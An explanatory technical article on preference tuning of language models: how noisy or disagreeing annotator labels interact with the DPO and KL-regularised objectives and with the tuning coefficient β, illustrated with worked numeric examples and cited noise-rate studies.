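# Noisy preference labels and how strongly to tune a language model on them

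## How preference labels change a language model

In preference tuning, developers train a language model to give answers that people prefer. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the marked ones. If developers tune the model too strongly on these labels, it learns the annotators' mistakes along with their judgement, and if they tune it too weakly, its answers change little.

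### The starting model and the preference pairs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. We write π(y | x) for the probability that model π gives answer y to prompt x. Preference tuning changes these probabilities.

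According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024), a language model is usually first pretrained on trillions of tokens, which teaches it to continue text, and then given supervised fine-tuning on curated instructions and responses, which teaches it to answer requests. Preference tuning starts from the resulting model. A frozen copy of that model, called the reference model and written π_ref in formulas, serves as a point of comparison during tuning. Where a program can check the answer, as with a maths result or code that has a test suite, developers can reward correctness directly. Preference labels are useful where no such check exists, for instance in judging whether a summary is good or a reply is helpful.

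Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test to help tune GPT-3 into InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The contractors first wrote example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Then, on another set of about 33,000 prompts, they ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36. These comparisons overlap, since every answer appears in several. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass, so they kept all the comparisons from one prompt together in the same training step.

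For an earlier OpenAI paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed annotators two summaries of a Reddit post and asked directly which was better. The summaries came from the current model, the starting model, the posts' writers and baselines. The team released about 65,000 of these comparisons.

The unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (w and l for "winner" and "loser"). The label records only which answer the annotator thought was better, not how much better or why.

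### From comparisons to scores

To learn from such pairs, developers need some link between a label and the quality of an answer. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

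The logistic function σ turns any number, here the gap between two scores, into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.69 gives about 67%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries.

This assumption is strong because it puts every answer to a prompt on a single scale, which rules out circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A). It also means that if annotators split evenly on a pair, the two answers get equal fitted scores, whether the answers are equally good or half the annotators misread the question.

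A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores. Developers usually build it from the starting model by replacing the last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to minimise

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the preference pairs. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one and large when the order is wrong.

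### Maximising the score while staying near the starting model

Once developers have a reward model, they can use reinforcement learning to tune the language model. The language model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The standard algorithm is PPO (proximal policy optimisation). This procedure alone would push the language model towards whatever answer scores highest, so developers subtract from the score a penalty for moving away from the starting model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps some variety in the language model's answers and stops it from drifting into kinds of answer that the reward model wasn't trained on, for which the scores mean little.

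The penalty uses the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which is the average, over answers that the tuned model writes, of the log of the tuned probability divided by the starting probability:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Divergence calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the starting model gives each half the time. If tuning shifts this to 80% A and 20% B, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5), or about 0.19 nats. A model that always answered A would have a divergence of 0.69 nats. Making a rare answer common produces a much larger divergence than making a likely answer somewhat likelier. If the starting model had given A only 1% of the time, moving it to 80% would produce a divergence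 of about 3.2 nats.

Real answers have many tokens, so the total divergence is larger. The simplest way to follow a reward model is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the divergence for this method as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 6 nats for the best of a thousand answers.

Putting reward and penalty together gives the KL-regularised objective:

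$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat the model moves from its starting point. In the two-answer case, suppose A's reward is 0.69 and B's is 0, which means annotators prefer A two times in three, and suppose β is 0.5. A model that stays at 50/50 gets an average reward of 0.35 with no penalty. A model that always answers A gets 0.69 minus a penalty of 0.35, which again leaves 0.35. The 80/20 model gets 0.55 minus a penalty of 0.10, which leaves 0.46, the highest of any split.

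That optimum has an exact formula for any reward and any number of answers:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

π* multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves that π* is optimal by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*.

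*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs: the starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. On this reading, the penalty accounts for what the starting model already had right, as well as acting as a safeguard. The formula also shows that tuning reweights the starting model's answers, so no finite reward can produce an answer to which the starting model gives zero probability.

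In practice nobody can calculate π* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Reinforcement learning approximates π* by trial and error. With PPO, developers have to hold four models in memory at once (the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model, and a value model that predicts future reward) and generate new answers at every step.

### Direct preference optimisation

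Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, runs the closed-form solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model that would be optimal for it:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

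Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and the awkward Z(x) term is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of a label that involves only the tuned model and the starting model. Training the language model to make the observed labels probable means minimising

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta m\big), \qquad m = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

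averaged over the preference pairs. The quantity m is the margin: how much the gap in log-probability between the chosen and the rejected answer has grown since the start of tuning. It begins at zero on every pair, because the model in training begins as a copy of the starting model. The loss has the same shape as the reward-model loss, with βm where the difference in scores used to be. This is why Rafailov and colleagues describe the language model itself as an implicit reward model.

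The gradient shows what a training step does with one pair:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) scales these changes. It starts at one half for every pair, then falls towards zero as the model shifts towards the chosen answer or rises towards one as it shifts towards the rejected one. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that the pairs the model ranks most wrongly therefore get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that the factor is necessary because the model could degenerate without it.

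In the two-answer example, suppose many annotators label the pair and two thirds of them choose A. At 80/20, the margin in favour of A is 1.39, and multiplying it by β = 0.5 gives 0.69. Each label for A then raises the margin with weight one third, and each label for B lowers it with weight two thirds. There are twice as many labels for A, so in theory the effects cancel and the model stays at 80/20, the same split that the KL-regularised objective gives. But this balance requires labels for both answers. Most datasets have only one label per pair, and the loss on such a pair, taken alone, keeps falling as the margin for the chosen answer grows, without ever reaching a minimum.

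DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, without generating new ones during training. Rafailov and colleagues recommend starting from the model that wrote those answers. When they didn't have that model, as in their dialogue experiments, they fine-tuned another model on the preferred answers and used it instead.

### Win rate and gold reward

One of the two main ways researchers report the outcome of tuning is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the tuned model's answer to some comparison answer. A win rate means little unless the reader knows the judge and the comparison. Stiennon and colleagues had people compare their models' summaries with the ones Reddit users had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on preferences won 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size with supervised fine-tuning only. Controlling for length lowers the tuned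 models' win rates by about five points. Rafailov and colleagues also report about 61% for DPO on Reddit summaries, and 57% for PPO, but their judge was GPT-4, so the two figures of 61% aren't comparable. For dialogue they used the dataset's own chosen answers as the comparison, and Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) do the same in *β-DPO*.

The choice of judge can change which method appears better. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO, their own method, with summaries from PPO, human judges preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when the prompt simply asked for the better summary and 54% when it also asked which was more concise, so the change in wording reversed the result. GPT-4 agreed with individual humans about as often as humans agreed with one another, which suggests it is a reasonable judge.

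A gold reward defines the correct preferences in advance, so researchers don't have to decide whose judgments to use. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised answers against the small models while tracking the large model's score. This let them measure both the score being maximised and the score treated as true at any distance from the starting model, which would be very expensive with human judges. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with newer models. Its gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and labels up to 300,000 pairs, and models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learn from those labels.

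This control makes the experiments less realistic. A high score from a gold reward model doesn't guarantee that a person would like the answer. Its labels are also more consistent than human ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the answer with the higher gold score always wins the comparison, so the small reward models' errors come from their size, their training or the amount of data, never from a mistaken label. Aouad and colleagues add a version in which they draw each label at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the worse answer sometimes wins.

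## What counts as a noisy label and what counts as an informative one

In an experiment with a gold reward, a label is wrong if it contradicts that reward. Human preferences have no such standard, so calling a label wrong requires first choosing whose judgement it should have matched: a careful expert's, the majority's, or that of the person who asked the question. Label noise means labels that differ from the chosen judgement, and the noise rate, ε, is the share of labels that do.

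Most published noise rates don't quite meet this definition, because they measure how often two people, or a person and a model, disagree, without establishing which is right.

### How labels go wrong

Random flips are the simplest kind of noise. *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them with a fixed probability ε that a recorded label is the opposite of the true one, whatever the prompt and however different the answers. An annotator who clicks the wrong button makes this kind of error. Random flips are easy to analyse, but people make more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, so *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the probability of error vary from example to example.

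Some of that variation comes from answers of similar quality. If two summaries are about equally good, an annotator may pick either one, and may choose differently on another day. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) simulates this by dividing the gap between two gold scores by a constant and applying the logistic function to get the probability of each label. A larger constant makes the labels more random. With a constant of 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

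People seem to label more consistently when they see a bigger difference between two answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people judged the same pairs again after three days. When they had first called an answer much better, they chose the same side again 73.9% of the time (46 comparisons), against 58.6% when they had called it slightly better (29 comparisons), though these samples are small. Many datasets also force annotators to choose a side when they would rather call a tie. In a human check for *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators marked 39 of 96 pairs (about 40%) as equally good. Without that option, they would have had to label those pairs more or less at random.

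Language models make errors of their own when they label preferences. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) tested three models on pairs of very similar answers, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. When the verdict changed, the model had usually favoured whichever answer came first. Those models are old, but newer judges can still misjudge what people want. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared answers that used their personal details with answers that didn't. Even when a person had a strong preference, a language-model judge predicted it only 59.6% of the time, and it picked the personalised answer much more often than people did.

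That last error is a systematic bias, because the mistakes tend to go in one direction. The overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, and confidence bias, where annotators prefer a fluent answer that is wrong. Flattery would have a similar effect if annotators favoured answers that agreed with them. Zheng and colleagues tested for verbosity bias by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list at the front, which added length but no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time and GPT-4 9% of the time. Collecting more labels averages out random flips but makes a bias more consistent, and a model tuned on labels that favour padding will learn to pad its answers.

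Finally, annotators may disagree because they want different things. In this case there may be no single truth for a label to match.

### A pair that annotators split 70 to 30

Suppose ten annotators compare answers A and B, and seven prefer A. Are the other three wrong?

When seven of ten annotators choose answer A over answer B, we can't tell from the vote alone which labels are noisy. A may be slightly better, so that each annotator had a 70% chance of choosing it and the three votes for B are ordinary variation. A may be much better, and some annotators misread the question. Seven annotators may like short answers and three may like detail, in which case all ten would vote the same way again. Or B may be better, and A's confident tone fooled seven annotators.

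Asking why annotators disagreed can help separate noisy labels from informative ones. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair. Leaving out pairs where everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference, the researchers found that annotators preferred opposite answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and classified the causes. Verbosity played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of the HelpSteer2 ones, and in about a fifth of cases the prompt was so vague that both answers were based on reasonable interpretations of it. Overall, taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements.

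*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites this as evidence that fewer than 25% of disagreements are pure annotation error. The data don't fully support that claim. A disagreement can have several causes, so one that involves taste may also involve an annotator's mistake. The "errors" category in Zhang and colleagues' classification covers mistakes in the answers, which some annotators missed or minded less than others.

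Asking the same people again also helps, since an annotator with a settled taste should repeat their choice. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who had rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They conclude that this person had no preference to report. But a consistent label isn't necessarily valid. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be consistent while answering different questions, and they need clearer instructions.

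A stricter test grades each answer separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) counts a label as an error when the chosen answer has a lower quality grade than the rejected one, and treats differences that don't change the order as legitimate disagreement.

So the three votes for B are errors if the question has a right answer and those annotators missed it. If the annotators split because their tastes differ, the votes are errors only if the developer has decided, perhaps reasonably, that the model should serve people who share the majority's taste.

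Developers often make this decision without noticing when they replace several votes with the majority's choice, which turns a 70/30 split into the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined HelpSteer2 labels to predict helpfulness on a five-point scale. The model scored the chosen answer higher than the rejected one by 1.57 points on average where annotators agreed and by 1.22 points where they were split, so it treated contested pairs as fairly clear ones.

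### Measured rates

Gao, Alon and Metzler collected noise rates from earlier work and put the overall range at 20–40%. For people, they give 19–37%, which they describe as the noise in crowd workers' labels on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions. But these figures match results from Zheng and colleagues, who measured how often experts agreed with one another. Their 58 labellers were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues treated as experts. Pairs of labellers agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% of the time when ties also counted, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time.

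In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) cite three earlier papers for the claim that human annotators typically agree 60–75% of the time. They flip 25% of the labels in their own experiments to imitate this disagreement. Liang and colleagues found 57–76% agreement among people, language models and the original labels on Reddit summaries, which they interpreted as roughly 25–45% noise. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), annotators judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

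| Labels | Compared with | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | Each other | 19% without ties, 37% with ties |
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | The same experts | 15% without ties, 34% with ties |
| Language-model judges on Reddit summaries (Gao, Alon and Metzler) | Human labels | 22% |
| Language-model judges on Meta's helpfulness and safety data (Gao, Alon and Metzler) | Human labels | Just over 41% |
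| Reward models on four datasets (Gao, Alon and Metzler) | Human labels | 21–37% |
| Human annotators in three papers (Coste and colleagues) | Each other | 25–40% |
| Judgements of persuasiveness (*STATe-of-Thoughts*) | Each other | 44% |
| Users' choices (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Their own choices three days earlier | 32% |

If annotators make mistakes independently, their disagreement rate overstates how often each one is wrong. Suppose a pair has a right answer and two annotators each miss it with probability ε. They disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2ε(1−ε). Disagreement of 19% then corresponds to an ε of about 11%, and 25–40% to an ε of 15–28%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that an ε of 0.05 to 0.2 covers most real noise, which fits these converted figures better than the 20–40% range. But if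 both annotators fall for the same confident answer, they agree and are both wrong, so their agreement makes the labels look better than they are.

Pan and colleagues estimated noise with Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data) and 48% in SHP (the Stanford Human Preferences dataset). The flagged labels may be wrong, or the reasons for them may not be in the text. The figure for SHP is close to what random labels would produce, yet in Gao, Alon and Metzler's table a reward model disagrees with SHP's labels only 26% of the time. Part of the gap may arise because Pan and colleagues score answers one at a time, while the original annotators compared them.

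Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This figure comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful a prompt was from 0 to 100, so it doesn't measure errors in preference pairs. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, which means the erratic ratings pulled the verdicts towards "harmless" instead of cancelling out. The paper doesn't establish whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model.

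Agreement also depends heavily on what annotators judge. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) builds its preference pairs from specific criteria, such as whether the retrieved documents support each claim. Changing the language-model judge reversed only 1.2% of the pairs.

Expertise also matters, at least where experts agree. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compares ratings of emotional support using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two experts agreed on how well a reply soothes with a κ of 0.80, but lay raters agreed with the experts at only 0.53, which suggests that the lay raters missed something. The experts agreed less on whether a reply endorses the user's view, at 0.40 with each other and 0.41 with lay raters, so there was hardly a shared expert standard for judging the lay ratings.

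### What a flip does to a preference

Suppose a careful annotator would prefer A with probability p, and random flips then reverse a share ε of the labels. The recorded label favours A either because the annotator chose A and no flip occurred, or because the annotator chose B and a flip did:

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p), \qquad \tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

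Rearranging the first form gives the second, which shows that flips multiply every preference's distance from 50% by 1 − 2ε. With 25% noise, half of that distance remains, and with 50% noise, none does.

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.25, the observed probability is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. This is the same 70/30 split as before, but now some of the labels are errors. Of the 30% of labels that favour B, 22.5 points are flips and 7.5 points are what careful annotators would have chosen, so three quarters of the labels for B are errors.

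The effect on scores is larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1−p)). The table shows how 25% noise changes this gap.

| True probability | True score gap | Observed probability | Observed score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.745 | 1.07 |

Flipped labels shrink the gap most when the preference is clear. The true gap at 0.99 is more than twice the gap at 0.90, but after the flips the two are close. The observed gap cannot exceed ln((1−ε)/ε), which is 1.10 at this noise rate, however clear the preference is. A reward model trained on these labels would learn which answer is better but not how much better.

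The order of the two responses stays correct as long as the label error rate ε is below one half. On pairs where a bias makes most labels wrong, 1 − 2ε is negative, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

### How much one label tells

Now suppose a pair has one right answer, and nothing yet suggests which it is. A label for A appears with probability 1 − ε if A is better and with probability ε if B is better. By Bayes' rule, seeing the label multiplies the odds that A is better by (1−ε)/ε, which is the same as adding

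$$\ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

to the log-odds. At a noise rate of 0.2, one label adds 1.39, which makes the odds 4 to 1. At 0.05 it adds 2.94, which makes them 19 to 1. At 0.4 it adds only 0.41, or odds of 3 to 2.

If annotators err independently, the log-odds from their labels add. Two matching labels at ε = 0.2 give 2.77, almost as much as a single label at ε = 0.05, while two opposite labels cancel. A seven-to-three vote for A gives A a net four votes, which at ε = 0.2 makes the odds 256 to 1. Ten fairly careless annotators can therefore nearly settle a question of fact even when three of them dissent. This calculation gives false confidence if the annotators share a bias, and it doesn't apply if they are reporting different tastes.

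A single label with a 20% chance of being wrong supports log-odds of at most 1.39. The DPO loss on a single label has no minimum, so training can push the model's log-odds, βm, well past 1.39 and make the model overconfident. Some noise-correcting losses build in this limit.

### Reliable labels and informative labels

An informative label is likely to be right, and the model can learn something from it that its behaviour doesn't already reflect. A label can be almost certainly right without being informative. Suppose one answer is sensible and the other repeats the same sentence twenty times. Every annotator will choose the sensible one, but if the starting model almost never produces the repetitive answer, learning to avoid it changes nothing that users see. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also treats label noise and information content as separate properties of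 a dataset.

DPO doesn't make this distinction at the start of training because it weights every pair equally, whether the starting model handles the pair well or gets it badly wrong.

Bayes' rule shows why it is hard for a label to be both reliable and informative. With an error rate of ε = 0.2, a label favoring A raises a 50% chance that A is better to 80%. If the chance was already 95%, the label raises it only to 98.7%. If the chance was 5%, the label more than triples it, to 17%, but is still probably wrong. So a label that contradicts a good model could be either a mistake or one of the most useful labels in the dataset.

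Some researchers drop the doubtful cases. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that people often reversed their slight preferences, so it trained and tested its model only on strong ones, which left 291 of 673 pairs. But a model can also learn fine distinctions from close calls, and *β-DPO* describes pairs of similar answers as the informative ones.

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, take the opposite view and keep only pairs that the reference model separates clearly. For each answer they take the log-probability under the reference model and divide by the answer's length, so that long answers don't look improbable merely for being long. They keep a pair if the two results differ by at least a threshold δ:

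$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \ge \delta$$

Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter to which answer the reference model assigns the higher probability. In 64,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored every answer, pairs with a larger gap in probability also tended to have a larger gap in GPT-4's scores. The filter therefore selects clearer preferences without new labels.

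They then ran DPO with β = 0.01 on the full dataset and on filtered versions, and had GPT-4 grade the resulting models' answers to MT-Bench out of ten. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 7.40 with all the pairs and 7.80 with the clearest 31%. Another of the same size went from 7.74 to 7.88 with the clearest 57%. (Which one is Llama 3 and which is Llama 3.1 differs between the paper's table and text.) Mistral 7B improved from 6.96 to 7.13 with 70% of the pairs, but gained almost nothing with 48% or 21%. The largest gains were in coding, maths and reasoning, where one model improved by nearly a point.

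These results are suggestive at best. The paper reports no error bars, and the gains are below 0.2 points for every model except one Llama model. GPT-4 produced both the training scores and the test grades, so part of the improvement may come from matching GPT-4's scoring more closely. The baseline was also the full dataset rather than a random subset of the same size. If the number of passes through the data was the same for both, the filtered runs had fewer training steps, and gentler tuning alone might have helped.

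The two views of similar pairs may be compatible. A single noisy label on two similar answers is weak evidence, so leaving it out loses little, while several careful labels on the same pair could teach the model something it lacks. Diwan and colleagues' filter selects only for reliability. Among the pairs it keeps, those where the reference model strongly favours the rejected answer should be the most informative, and those where the model already favours the chosen answer should add little. The paper doesn't report results for the two groups separately.

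## What tuning strength means and what β controls

How much a preference label changes a model depends on the label and on how strongly developers tune. Tuning strength is how far training moves the model from its starting point towards the labelled preferences. It depends on the coefficient β, the learning rate (which scales each update), the number of updates, the number of epochs (passes through the dataset) and when developers stop. In best-of-n sampling, which involves no training, n sets the strength. By Gao, Schulman and Hilton's formula, choosing the best of 4 answers gives a distance of only about 0.64 nats from the starting model.

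### Settings and outcomes

β is a setting, whereas the KL divergence that the tuned model reaches is an outcome. Two runs with the same β can end at very different divergences if one has a higher learning rate or goes on for longer.

KL divergence is an imperfect measure of tuning strength, because it counts movement in every direction, including directions that the labels don't support. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes a related point about DPO: its loss controls the ratio between two answers' probabilities but not how far each probability moves. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B 10% of the time each, and other answers the remaining 80%. Here are three models that tuning could produce:

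| A | B | Other answers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 4% | 80% | 0.04 nats |
| 0.8% | 0.2% | 99% | 0.18 nats |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.80 nats |

In all three, A is four times as likely as B, so the margin is 1.39 and the DPO loss on this pair is the same. The second model has moved further than the first, but it gives A, the preferred answer, far less often than the starting model did.

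### Many labels on one pair

The effect of β is easier to see with only two possible answers, because the margin then determines the divergence. Suppose again that the starting model gives A and B 50% of the time each, and that many annotators label the pair, with 80% choosing A. The log-odds of their preference are ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

As before, the margin m settles where the upward push from the labels for A equals the downward push from the labels for B. Here that happens when σ(βm) = 0.8, which means βm = 1.39, or

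$$m = \frac{1.39}{\beta}$$

Because the model started at even odds, m is also its final log-odds in favour of A.

| β | Final log-odds | How often the model gives A | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 57% | 0.01 nats |
| 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 0.19 nats |
| 0.5 | 2.77 | 94% | 0.47 nats |
| 0.1 | 13.9 | Almost 100% | 0.69 nats |

At β = 1, the model gives A as often as annotators prefer it. A higher β keeps the model closer to 50/50, and a lower β exaggerates the majority's preference. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), the model stays near its starting point as β grows and gives only the answers with the highest reward as β approaches zero.

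Wu and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical β for DPO. In this example, that value makes the odds for A about a million to one. Long answers need a smaller change per token to reach these odds, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If both answers had 200 tokens, raising the probability of each token in A by about 3.5% and lowering that of each token in the other answer by the same percentage would produce the same margin.

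A low β works much like a majority vote, even when the majority is small. At β = 0.1, if 55% of the labels prefer A, the tuned model gives A 88% of the time. If the labels for B are mistakes, this mostly removes their effect. If they come from people with different tastes, the model rarely gives the answer those people want.

### One label on one pair

Now suppose the pair has only one label, as in most preference datasets, and it favours A. Without a label for B to push the margin down, the DPO loss has no minimum, whether β is 0.1 or 5. A's probability therefore keeps rising towards 100% until training stops.

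*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains the problem using the formula for the optimal model. If A beats B in every comparison in the data, the Bradley–Terry model can match the data only with an infinite gap between their scores. The optimal log-odds are that gap divided by β, which is still infinite, so the optimal model never gives B, whatever the value of β.

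A single label looks like a 100% preference even when annotators are far from unanimous. If 80% of annotators would choose A and the rest B, even three annotators will all agree 52% of the time. A single label will favour B one time in five, and training on it then pushes the model towards always giving B.

When some labels for a pair favour one answer and some favour the other, β sets the margin at which they balance. Without opposing labels, β changes how quickly the margin grows but doesn't limit it. Unlike KL-regularised reinforcement learning, DPO has no separate penalty that pulls the model back towards its starting point. The reference model only sets the point from which the loss measures the margin.

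Azar and colleagues tested DPO on a toy problem with three answers and one label for each pair: A over B, B over C and A over C. They ran 18,000 updates at several values of β, and at every value DPO converged to giving only A. They propose another loss, IPO (identity preference optimisation), which gives each margin a finite target.

They also suggest why training a separate reward model may be safer. The reward model's loss has no minimum on a single label either, but in practice developers regularise the reward model, so the gap between its scores stays finite. This lets β limit how far the language model moves when developers tune it against these scores. If the gap is 3, the best log-odds are 3/β, so A gets 65% at β = 5 and 95% at β = 1.

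The toy problem exaggerates the danger for language models in one respect. It adjusts the probabilities of three answers directly, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit how large a margin grows. With a single epoch, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments, each label also contributes to only one update.

The margin also grows more and more slowly. In the two-answer example, if each update is proportional to the gradient, bringing βm to 10 takes about 145 times as many updates as bringing it to 5. This slowdown offers little protection at a low β, though. At β = 0.1, the margin is already 50 when βm reaches 5, compared with the 13.9 that many labels would support.

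### How β affects each update

In the DPO gradient, each pair pushes its margin m up with strength βσ(−βm), so β has two opposing effects. At the first update the margin is zero and the push is β/2, so a β ten times as large makes the push ten times as strong. But a larger β also makes the push fade at a smaller margin. At a margin of 2, σ(−βm) has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12 if β is 1, but only to 0.45 if β is 0.1.

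Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, works out what this means for where training ends. The analysis assumes that a pair stops affecting the model once its push falls below some small threshold t. The threshold stands in for the things that end learning in practice, such as noise in the updates, a falling learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting βσ(−βm) equal to t gives

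$$m_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\beta}{t} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2t$$

If β is 2t or less, the push is too weak from the start and the model doesn't move. Above that, the final margin rises to a peak at a β of about 4.6t and then shrinks. With a threshold of 0.001, a single label for A in the two-answer example gives these results:

| β | Push at the first update | Margin when training stops | How often the model gives A |
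|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 85% |
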